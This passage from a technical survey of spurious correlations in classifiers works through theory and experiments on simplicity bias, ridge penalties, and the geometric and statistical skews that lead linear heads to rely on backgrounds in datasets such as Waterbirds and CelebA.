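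Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strength. They multiply each row of the feature matrix by its label and take the singular value decomposition. Each resulting orthogonal direction is a feature, and its singular value $s_j$ is the feature's strength. The response $z_j$ measures how much the trained model's outputs use feature $j$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing $s_1^2$ lowers the final value of $z_2$. They prove that this happens with two features when $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$, the loss is logistic with an L2 penalty, and the training examples contain a small mixture of both features. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is approximate for a deep network but exact for a linear head.

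The effect should be strongest when the spurious feature agrees with the label on every training example. When it doesn't, the spurious feature gives the minority examples a negative margin, and at a margin of $-3$ an example's gradient factor is 0.95. These few examples therefore keep moving the head toward the core feature after the majority's gradients have become small. How far the head moves depends on how long training runs.

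Pezeshki and colleagues used a dataset of colored digits in which the label indicates whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Color agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network trained on gray versions of the same images reached 73.0%, so the shapes were learnable. Adding a penalty on the size of the outputs raised test accuracy on the colored digits to 68.4%, though Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty with access to the test data.

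This experiment does not isolate the effect of strength. Because some labels are wrong, shape can predict at most 75% of the training labels, while color predicts about 85%. Minimizing average training loss therefore favors color, however strongly the images express it.

### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two causes, a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature's sign matches the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated pairs of core and shortcut features with chosen predictivities, then embedded both in 100-dimensional inputs. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number (amplification) and less available by passing it through random nonlinear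 layers (nesting).

The experiments compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible linear classifier, which uses the shortcut only as much as the shortcut's predictivity justifies. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks favored the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favored a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. In an image version, a ResNet-18 also preferred a less predictive feature when that feature was the color of a larger shape.

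Networks without nonlinear layers, however, were nearly unbiased. The experiment used squared error on 3,200 training examples with overlapping classes, and all the inputs lay in a plane because each was a combination of two fixed vectors. Under these conditions, least squares has a single solution, and its predictions do not depend on feature scale because a feature 64 times larger gets a weight 64 times smaller. Logistic regression on separable data does not meet these conditions, so the result does not contradict the claim that linear heads favor large features.

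Hermann and colleagues also prove that wide linear networks have no availability bias, while networks with ReLU units do. The linear theorem is limited evidence about heads, because its proof leaves out the effect of feature scale on the direction of the score. The theorem assumes that examples within each class hardly vary, in which case the learned score is proportional to the dot product between the input and the positive class's mean. The proof then rescales a feature in the part of the formula that sets the size of the score, which leaves the direction unchanged, so the proof finds no sensitivity to scale. If the core feature $z_c$ has amplification 1, the shortcut $z_s$ has amplification 3 and their means are equal, the score is in fact proportional to $z_c + 9 z_s$. The max-margin head in the two-feature example gives the same weights.

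One of their experiments did use frozen features. They trained only the output layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to classify birds in variants of Waterbirds, and tested it on birds whose background was typical of the wrong class. Accuracy on these images rose when they changed the training images by enlarging the bird or by removing patches of the background, blurring it or adding noise to it. Accuracy also depended on the agreement between background and label, but this did not account for all the variation. Since the encoder never trained on the biased images, the changes in accuracy must have come from how strongly its fixed features represented the background.

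### Ridge penalties and model size

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli analyze linear regression with squared loss and a ridge (L2) penalty. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, such as a boat and the water around it. The label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part of an input with that of an unrelated example, such as a truck, and compute the covariance $\mathcal{C}$ between the model's output and the original label. If the model ignores the spurious part, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero.

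They measure simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance matrix. A background that varies mostly along a few directions is simple in this sense. Their upper bound on $\mathcal{C}$ grows with this eigenvalue, and also when knowing the core part leaves little uncertainty about the spurious part.

Without a penalty, and with at least as many examples as features, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average over the label noise, because least squares recovers the true weights on the core part plus an error unrelated to the background. As the penalty grows, $\mathcal{C}$ first rises and then falls back toward zero. Under conditions that large datasets tend to meet, the penalty with the lowest test loss provably lies in the range where $\mathcal{C}$ is still rising. Tuning the penalty on data like the training data therefore selects a model that relies on the background.

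A small calculation shows how this works. Let the core feature equal the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let the spurious feature be $+5$ or $-5$, agreeing in sign with the label on 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds. With unlimited data and a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ added to the mean squared error, the two features contribute

$$\frac{4.75 + \lambda}{\lambda^2 + 26\lambda + 4.75} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{22.5\,\lambda}{\lambda^2 + 26\lambda + 4.75}$$

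to the margin of a majority example. On a minority example, the spurious contribution is subtracted.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.89 | $-0.53$ |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 | $-0.64$ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 | $-0.17$ |

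Here $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.9 times the spurious contribution, so it peaks near a penalty of 2.2. At a penalty of 100, $\mathcal{C}$ is much smaller, but only because the penalty has shrunk every output. The head still misclassifies all minority examples, and it relies on the spurious feature, relative to the core one, more than at any smaller penalty. A small $\mathcal{C}$ under a heavy penalty therefore does not indicate robust classification. The penalty is harmful in this example because of the spurious feature's scale. If that feature were $+1$ or $-1$, the head would classify every minority example correctly at any penalty.

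The zero at $\lambda = 0$ depends on the assumption that the core part determines the label up to noise that is unrelated to the background. If the core feature is instead the label plus noise of variance 1, as in the memorization model, and the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with the same 95% agreement, then least squares with unlimited data and no penalty gives the core feature a weight of 0.16 and the spurious feature 0.76. The spurious feature gets more weight because it predicts the training labels more accurately, not because of its scale or a penalty.

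The Waterbirds experiment with the frozen ResNet-18 used a random-features head, and a theorem about random features helps explain the effect of model size. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when the number of random features grows faster than the number of examples, regression on them gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression on the raw inputs with a larger penalty. The linear regression has this added penalty even when the random-features model has none, and the added penalty grows with the curvature of the nonlinear function that produces the features. In a test with 800 input variables and 2,000 examples, the model using tanh corresponded to a penalty of about 0.05 and relied on the spurious part, while the model using a nearly linear function corresponded to about 0.005 and hardly did. A large model can thus rely on a spurious feature under ERM without any explicit penalty.

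Their experiments used artificial Gaussian data, colored digits and CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. For the photographs, they evened out the variance of the background pixels to different degrees before fitting. More even variance lowered $\mathcal{C}$ but raised the test loss on ordinary images. All these models took raw inputs, so the experiments support the theory but don't test it on an encoder's features.

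### Whether spurious features are the simple ones

None of this explains why a spurious feature should be the simple one. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that it is, but they cannot test this on their datasets because they chose which feature would be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies use partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature.

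Lim and colleagues looked for evidence by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA. They measured how well different labelings of 500 training images aligned with the kernel's leading eigenvectors, the directions that the network learns fastest. The shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones. This supports the premise, but they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting what the trained network predicted, which favors labels the network had found easy to learn. The network also adjusted all its layers to the biased data. In their model of clustered data, the variance along a cluster's direction increases with the cluster's share of the examples, so a 95% majority can make a spurious feature look simple regardless of the encoder.

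*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by its correlation with the label, exceeds the core feature's strength. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the correlation is 0.9, so the spurious feature must be more than 11% stronger than the core feature for this to happen.

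The spurious feature is sometimes weaker than the core feature. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel whose position gave away the label. Stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for most of early training. Muon, an optimizer that learns strong and weak features at similar speeds, picked up the pixel sooner and did worse on digits without it. When the researchers made the pixel bright enough, gradient descent did worse than Muon. A preference for strong features protects the model from spurious ones as long as the core feature is stronger.

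Other studies of trained networks also complicate the premise. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that a network's preferred feature depends on the amount of training data. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a spurious feature can greatly slow the learning of the core feature even when the two are about equally complex.

The most direct test for linear heads is to remove the differences in variance and see whether the minority benefits. Holstege and colleagues did this by whitening the features of encoders that had been fine-tuned on the biased data and then frozen. Before whitening, the heads on all three benchmarks lined up with directions of large variance. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, as expected if the background lay along such directions. On MultiNLI, whitening also moved the head to directions of smaller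 variance but did not significantly change worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence entails another.

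## Geometric and statistical skews (2020)

The theories so far each put the core feature at a disadvantage. In the memorization model of Sagawa and colleagues, it is noisy, so it misclassifies some examples in every group. In the experiments on simplicity bias, it is reliable but harder to learn. Neither disadvantage obviously applies to a photograph in which the animal's shape determines the label. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether linear classifiers would rely on a spurious feature even without these disadvantages. They found two separate reasons why they would, which they called geometric skew and statistical skew.

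### Five constraints on an easy task

The paper's theory covers only "easy-to-learn" tasks, which satisfy five constraints. Each constraint rules out a simpler explanation for why ERM fails.

1. The core feature predicts the label perfectly. If it were noisy, the spurious feature would add information, and the most accurate classifier on the training distribution would use both.
2. The core feature has the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose that the true boundary lies at $-0.5$ but all the training examples lie at $\pm 2$ and $\pm 3$. The max-margin boundary then falls at 0, and a positive test example at $-0.4$ lands on the wrong side, although the task has no spurious feature at all.
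3. Within each class, the core and spurious features are independent. If the two always added up to 1 in the positive class and to $-1$ in the negative class, the max-margin boundary would run parallel to those two lines and weight both features equally.
4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, $-B$ and $+B$, like a background that is either grass or sand. With hundreds of weakly correlated spurious features, their sum could separate the classes without the core feature.
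5. The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates. If the second coordinate instead held their sum, with a core value of $\pm 1$ and a spurious value of $\pm 0.5$ unrelated to the label, the max-margin weights would be 0.8 and 0.4. The second weight exposes the classifier to changes in the spurious value.

The fifth constraint is less strict than it looks, because rotating the feature space doesn't change the classifiers' behavior. An encoder satisfies the constraint if it represents the animal and the background along perpendicular directions, which real encoders don't necessarily do.

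The simplest task that meets all five constraints has only four distinct points. The core feature equals the label $y$, and the spurious feature equals $yB$ with probability $p \geq 1/2$ and $-yB$ otherwise. The four points correspond to cows on grass, camels on sand, and the two reversed pairings. The earlier example with a single disagreeing point showed that the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature on such data. This puzzled Nagarajan and colleagues, because the four points seem to capture everything essential about cows and camels but do not reproduce the failure.

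### Geometric skew

Every cow in the four-point example is equally easy to recognize, but in real data some examples are harder than others. To see how this affects a max-margin classifier, Nagarajan and colleagues split the handwritten digits of MNIST into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They passed each image through a fixed layer of 50,000 random ReLU units and fitted the classifier on the outputs, with no spurious feature present. The norm of the classifier's weights grew as they added training images. It also grew when they used random features of two CIFAR10 classes.

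Each new example adds a constraint to the minimum-norm problem, so the norm can never fall. It doesn't have to keep rising, though, and on the four points it stays at 1 as the sample grows. Nagarajan and colleagues observe the growth but do not explain it, though they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

Now attach a spurious feature to each example, equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and usually agreeing with the label. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest weight vector on the core features alone that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the shortest one that does this for the minority examples. The minority is a small part of the data, so if norms grow with sample size, $w_{\text{min}}$ is shorter than $w_{\text{all}}$. The gap between the two norms is the geometric skew, and the ratio

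$$r = \frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

measures it on a scale from 0 (extreme skew) to 1 (none).

A head that uses only core features has norm $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. A head can instead put a weight of 1 on the spurious feature and $2w_{\text{min}}$ on the core features. For each minority example, the core features then contribute at least 2 to the margin and the spurious feature subtracts 1, which leaves at least 1. For each majority example, the spurious feature contributes 1, which is enough as long as $w_{\text{min}}$ does not misclassify the example. The squared norm of this head is $4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2 + 1$, which is far below $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$ when $r$ is small.

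The proof turns this comparison into a bound on the spurious weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ of the max-margin classifier. The classifier can't be longer than the head just described. If $w_{\text{sp}}$ is below 1, the core features must also supply a margin of at least $1 - w_{\text{sp}}$ on every example, which takes a norm of at least $(1 - w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Putting the two together gives

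$$w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 - \sqrt{4r^2 + \frac{1}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2}}.$$

A bound in the other direction comes from the minority. A positive spurious weight lowers the margin of every minority example by $w_{\text{sp}}$, and the core features have to make up the loss, which takes a norm of at least $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{min}}\|$. The max-margin classifier is no longer than $w_{\text{all}}$, so $1 + w_{\text{sp}}$ is at most $1/r$. The theorem, in its informal version, combines both bounds:

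$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The published lower bound is correct but looser than the one the proof establishes, because it has $r$ under the square root where the proof has $r^2$, and $r$ is at most 1. The table compares the two bounds when $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is large enough to ignore the last term.

| Ratio $r$ | Published lower bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ | Lower bound from the proof | Upper bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ |
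|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 24 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | none | none | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | none | none | 0 |

Flipping the spurious feature of a majority example lowers its margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified once $w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds 1/2. The published bound guarantees a weight this large only for $r$ below 1/16, and the bound from the proof guarantees it for $r$ below 1/4. The upper bound rules it out for $r$ above 2/3. For $r$ between 1/4 and 2/3, the theorem allows either outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that they did not aim for tight numbers.

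For a spurious feature of size $B$, *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* gives a full version of the theorem that bounds $Bw_{\text{sp}}$, the amount the feature adds to a score. The term $1/\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$ becomes $1/(B\|w_{\text{all}}\|)^2$, so the theorem guarantees no weight on a spurious feature that is too small. The feature has to be large compared with $1/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the margin that the core features provide, rather than with the core features as a whole. A modest background signal can therefore become large by this measure as the training set grows and the core margin shrinks. This links the result to feature scale, which Holstege and colleagues measure by variance, without reference to the number of examples.

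### A worked case in two dimensions

Multiply each example's features by its label, as before, and suppose that this puts the hardest majority example at $(1, 2)$ and the hardest minority example at $(5, -2)$, with the core feature first. The spurious feature has size 2. The max-margin problem is to find the shortest $w$ with

$$w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 5w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1.$$

Both constraints hold with equality at the solution. Adding them gives $6w_1 = 2$, so the weights are $(1/3,\, 1/3)$ and their norm is 0.47. A head that uses only the core feature would need a weight of 1 because of the hard majority example. It would need a weight of only 1/5 for the minority alone, so $r$ is 0.2. The flipped point $(1, -2)$, which is the hard majority example on the other background, has a margin of $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, so the head misclassifies it.

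The spurious contribution $Bw_{\text{sp}}$ is 2/3 here. The bound from the proof guarantees at least 0.36, while the published bound gives no guarantee because the core margin of 1 is half the size of the spurious feature. If the spurious feature had size 0.5 instead of 2, the weights would be $(0.8,\, 0.4)$ and the flipped point would have a margin of $+0.6$.

Under the third constraint, hard cases are equally common on both backgrounds, but the minority has no example at $(1, -2)$ because it is so small. If 1% of all examples have a core value of 1 and the rest have 5, then 1,000 majority examples will almost certainly include a hard one, while 10 minority examples have a 90% chance of including none. Adding a single example at $(1, -2)$ to the training set changes the solution to $(1, 0)$, which gives the spurious feature no weight. The extreme-value explanation for subsampling also relies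 on the fact that smaller samples are less likely to contain rare hard examples. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reports the same effect in a two-feature model, where the margin in the sparser group was much greater than the true margin when the sample was small.

This small case also shows that the theorem bounds the spurious weight, not the error rate. With a single core feature, the head can fail only on a new minority example whose core value is lower than that of every minority example in training. With $n_{\text{min}}$ minority training examples, the chance of that is $1/(n_{\text{min}}+1)$, or about 0.4% for the 240 or so in Waterbirds. A large spurious weight produces a large error only if the core part of the head generalizes poorly from a few minority examples to new ones. That takes many core dimensions, and the resulting failure is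 close to the memorization that Sagawa and colleagues describe.

### Experiments on the geometric skew

In the MNIST experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added one spurious coordinate to the 50,000 random features. Its magnitude was 100, about a tenth of the feature vector's norm. They varied how often it agreed with the label in training from 50% to 100% and made it always disagree at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. A CIFAR10 version showed similar drops. It used only two of the ten classes because random features classified a five-against-five split badly even without distribution shift. Both experiments used frozen features, but these came from a random layer rather than a pretrained network.

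In a second linear experiment, the task was to predict obesity from a table of 16 personal attributes, such as height, weight and habits, which became 20 features after encoding. The spurious feature was whether the person mainly used public transport. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data, where this feature was nearly unrelated to the label, made no mistakes on the test set. The feature's weight was 0.8% of the length of the weight vector. Nagarajan and colleagues then drew a biased training set in which the feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. After training on this set, the feature's weight rose to 12% of the length of the weight vector, and accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. They confirmed that the norm needed to fit the data without the transport feature grows with the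 number of examples. This is the paper's closest experiment to a linear head on meaningful fixed features.

In the remaining tests, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks from scratch, so the features could adapt to the bias. The theorem does not cover these networks, and a network's margin has no agreed definition, so they measured how far the weights moved from their starting point during training. That distance grew with the size of the training set for a fully connected network on MNIST. For a ResNet on CIFAR10, it grew when the learning rate was fixed but leveled off when the learning rate decayed. The evidence for growing norms is therefore less consistent in networks than in linear models.

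They then looked for the failures themselves:

- In a ten-class CIFAR10 task, they drew colored lines on each image. The pattern matched the class in half of the training images and was one of the nine others in the rest. The accuracy of the ResNet dropped by 10% or more under a shifted correlation.
- In a task with 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, 99.9% of the training images had a bluish tint and only about 20 images were greenish, with no relation between tint and label. Accuracy dropped by 20% or more when all the test images were greenish.
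- In another CIFAR10 task, every image had a line in its third color channel, regardless of class, and the line was brighter at test time. Accuracy dropped by 27% or more.

The cat and dog images are the most surprising case, since nothing visible correlates with the label. Each picture is split between a blue and a green channel. The sum of the channels is the same picture whatever the tint, while their difference is the picture multiplied by a positive number for bluish images and a negative number for greenish ones. A classifier that uses the difference labels nearly all the training images correctly but predicts the opposite label on the greenish ones, which makes the difference a spurious feature with a minority of about 20 images. The failure diminished when 10% of the training images were greenish, as the geometric argument predicts.

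The brighter line breaks the fifth constraint because the third channel holds a faint copy of the photograph along with the line. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this explanation by blanking out the photograph in that channel, and changing the line's brightness then had no effect on accuracy. The example with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 has the same structure. Its prediction flips only when the spurious value moves from 0.5 to more than 3 against the label, which is consistent with the classifier failing only when the line is much brighter.

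Breaking the fourth constraint had the largest effect. In an MNIST task, each pixel in a second channel agreed with the label 55% of the time in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. A single pixel is barely predictive at these rates, but even at 55%, the sum of all 784 points to the right class for more than 99% of images. When all of these pixels disagreed with the label at test time, accuracy fell to zero. A pretrained encoder may well spread a background over many weakly predictive features, so this case is relevant to real heads even though the main theorem excludes it.

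### Statistical skew

The four points have no geometric skew, and the max-margin classifier has no spurious weight. But when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples of these points with the logistic loss, its spurious share seemed to settle at a positive value, which was higher for higher $p$. This happens because gradient descent converges slowly, as Soudry and colleagues had proved. Nagarajan and colleagues also showed how this delay depends on the strength of the correlation.

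With the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, one can solve the four-point case exactly. Take $B = 1$ and write $w_{\text{core}}$ for the weight on the core feature. The loss is

$$L = p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}})}.$$

The two exponents contain the margin of the majority, $u = w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}$, and the margin of the minority, $v = w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes them at the rates

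$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-u}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-v},$$

so each margin evolves without regard to the other. Starting from zero weights, the solutions are $u = \ln(1 + 2pt)$ and $v = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$. Half the difference and half the sum of these give the weights:

$$w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t} \;\to\; \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac12\ln\bigl[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\bigr] \approx \ln t.$$

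The first gradient step points along the average of the label-multiplied examples, $(1,\, 2p-1)$, so with $p = 0.9$ the spurious weight starts at 80% of the core weight. It then climbs to $\tfrac12\ln 9$, or 1.10, and stays there, because the majority is nine times as numerous as the minority and the two groups' gradients on the spurious weight cancel once the majority's margin is larger by $\ln 9$. Weighting an example by 9 would cause the same logarithmic shift. The spurious weight never shrinks, and its share falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically.

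| Training time $t$ | $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{core}}$ at $p = 0.9$ | $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{core}}$ at $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| $10^6$ | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.04 | 0.09 |

In practice, $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Nagarajan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 on these points, so reaching $t = 10^6$ would take a billion steps.

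This leftover weight does less damage than the weight from geometric skew. The minority margin $v$ is positive from the first step, so the classifier never misclassifies any of the four points, even if every test example comes from the minority. It can fail if the spurious feature is also larger at test time than in training. At $t = 100$ and $p = 0.9$, a conflicting spurious value must be about 3.8 times its training size to change the prediction.

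Theorem 2 of the paper extends the analysis to any easy task whose dataset has no geometric skew, which in this case means that the core features have identical distributions in the majority and minority samples. The max-margin classifier then has no spurious weight. Reversing the sign of that weight would give an equally short solution, and the average of the two would be shorter still unless the weight was already zero. For gradient descent on the exponential loss, the theorem compares the spurious part of an example's score with the core part:

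$$c_1\,\frac{g(p)}{\ln t} \;\le\; \frac{B\,w_{\text{sp}}(t)}{|w_{\text{core}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{core}}|} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{h(p)}{\ln t}.$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, $g(p) = \ln(1+p) - \ln\bigl(1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr)$ and $h(p) = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$. For large $t$, the exact four-point ratio is about $\tfrac12 h(p)/\ln t$, which has the form of the upper bound with a constant of one half. Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$ and increase with $p$, but they are far apart for strong correlations because $h(p)$ goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, while $g(p)$ goes only to $\ln 2$. The full version of the lower bound also weakens when some training examples have much larger margins than others under the max-margin classifier.

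The upper bound follows from a simple equation that holds for any number of core features. The spurious weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{dt} = A(t)\,B\,\bigl(p\,e^{-Bw_{\text{sp}}} - (1-p)\,e^{Bw_{\text{sp}}}\bigr),$$

where $A(t)$ is the average of $e^{-w_{\text{core}}\cdot x_{\text{core}}}$ over the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The bracket is zero when $Bw_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a weight that starts at zero can't pass that point. The cap doesn't depend on the scale of the spurious feature. At the 95% correlation of Waterbirds it is 1.47, so without geometric skew the background could never add more than 1.47 to a training example's score. A head would overcome this on new examples as soon as their core score exceeded 1.47, which for a hard example may take a long time.

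### Duplicating the majority

Any classifier trained by gradient descent on a biased dataset is exposed to both skews. To test the statistical skew alone, Nagarajan and colleagues copied examples, which leaves the max-margin problem unchanged because copies add no new constraints. They took 30,000 MNIST images and made two versions of each, one with a second channel that agreed with the label and one with a second channel that disagreed. These 60,000 images formed the control dataset, which has neither skew. For the experimental dataset, they added 270,000 copies drawn from the agreeing images, bringing the total to 330,000 and the ratio of majority to minority examples to 10 to 1.

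A fully connected network trained on the experimental dataset was less accurate than one trained on the control when the spurious channel's brightness and its correlation with the label changed at test time. The same design on CIFAR10, with the colored lines and a ResNet, gave the same result. The ratio there was about 9 to 1 instead of the intended 10 to 1, and overall accuracy was low because the 455,000 training images were copies of only 5,000 photographs.

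The CIFAR10 network trained on the control data, which had neither skew, was not fully robust either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how networks learn their representations. In linear models, their upper bounds show that the spurious weight vanishes when both skews do, so the two skews probably account for every failure of linear models trained by gradient descent on easy tasks. Heads on frozen features can still fail for other reasons if the encoder breaks one of the five constraints.

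A linear version of the same test used the obesity data. Two training sets of 500 examples each had equal numbers of unique people in the majority and minority groups, but duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. The spurious weight was still slowly approaching its final value near zero after as many as 10,000 passes through the data, well more than were needed to fit every example. It approached that value more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

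### A different remedy for each skew

Copying minority examples until the groups are equal in size removes the statistical skew. On the four points, this sets $p$ to one half, which keeps the spurious weight at zero throughout training. Copying does not change the geometric skew, for the same reason that reweighting does not change the max-margin solution. Nagarajan's later slides on the paper make this point and add that copying the same few examples many times leads to overfitting.

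Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest an L2 penalty because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. The four points show why this helps less than hoped. With a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|^2$ added to the exponential loss and $p = 0.9$, the ratio of spurious to core weight at the optimum is 0.31 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.15 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. Training without a penalty reaches 0.15 by about $t = 2{,}000$. The penalty makes gradient descent converge sooner, but the solution still has a spurious weight and is close to max-margin only when the penalty is tiny.

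The paper proposes a balanced margin for the geometric skew. It multiplies the margins of minority examples by a small constant $c$ before maximizing the smallest margin, which makes the minority artificially harder to fit and requires knowing which examples belong to it. In the two-dimensional case, $c = 1/5$ produces the weights $(1, 0)$ exactly, so the head ignores the spurious feature. A smaller constant, $c = 1/10$, overcorrects and produces the weights $(1.83,\, -0.42)$, so the head relies on the spurious feature in the opposite direction. The right constant depends on the skew, which is hard to know in advance.

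The slides recommend combining the remedies because they address different problems. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) does this with a corrected loss meant to reduce both skews and a second step that targets the geometric skew by mixing existing minority examples to create new ones. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021) interpreted existing robustness methods as addressing one skew or the other and evaluated them on several image datasets. They found that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the images, which is a problem for any remedy that depends on labels to identify the minority examples.

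### Norm growth on pretrained encoders

The geometric skew depends on how quickly the core-feature norm grows with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on random features and on the obesity table, and indirectly in networks trained from scratch. No one appears to have published the same measurement for the frozen features of a pretrained encoder, so the value of $r$ for a linear head on Waterbirds or CelebA is unknown.

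Nagarajan and colleagues note that measuring $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ requires deleting the spurious feature and fitting a classifier on what remains. This is easy when the feature is an artificial coordinate, but in natural image datasets it is often unclear what the spurious feature is. Waterbirds might allow an approximation, because its makers cut the birds out with masks. One could paste the same birds onto a plain background, extract frozen features, and record the max-margin norm as the sample grows. The data would also have to be linearly separable.

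The norm's growth rate strongly affects the bound at realistic imbalances. Suppose 5% of the examples are in the minority, as in Waterbirds, and the spurious feature is large compared with the core margin. If the norm grew like the square root of the number of examples, $r$ would be about 0.22, and the bound from the proof would guarantee that the background adds at least 0.55 to a majority example's margin. If it grew like the fourth root, $r$ would be about 0.47 and the guarantee would drop to 0.05.

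## When larger models and reweighting fail, and when they do not (2021 to 2025)

By 2021, many papers assumed that overparameterization harms minority groups, although Sagawa and colleagues had found this in 2020 only for models trained on a reweighted loss. Later work showed that the conclusion changes with any of the loss, the layers trained, the margin constraints and the assumed shape of the data.

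### Larger models under plain ERM

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained several image networks and BERT at varying depths and widths. They used plain ERM, the usual choice when nobody has labeled the groups. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the usual CelebA task of predicting hair color, and a second CelebA task of predicting lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Each network started from either pretrained or random weights, and all its layers were trained on the biased data until it fitted nearly every example.

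Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained networks did better, and a ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on the two CelebA tasks or for any network trained from scratch. Because size helped only pretrained networks, the gains probably came from the better features that larger networks learn in pretraining rather than from added capacity.

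Pham and colleagues also repeated the Waterbirds experiment that trains only a head on random combinations of frozen ResNet-18 outputs, but with plain ERM instead of the reweighted loss. Worst-group error fell as the head grew and settled near 50% beyond about 1,000 features. In the 2020 version, which used reweighting, a small head did much better than large ones. The two results are compatible because reweighting helps small heads but not large ones. Large heads therefore look harmful under reweighting, while heads of every size do badly under ERM.

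*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) reports that, with effective regularization, overparameterized models were fairer than smaller ones on Waterbirds and CelebA. Early stopping worked best on Waterbirds, and loss flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a set level, worked best on CelebA. Both methods keep the margins from growing, and example weights lose their effect only when margins are large.

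### Features or classifier

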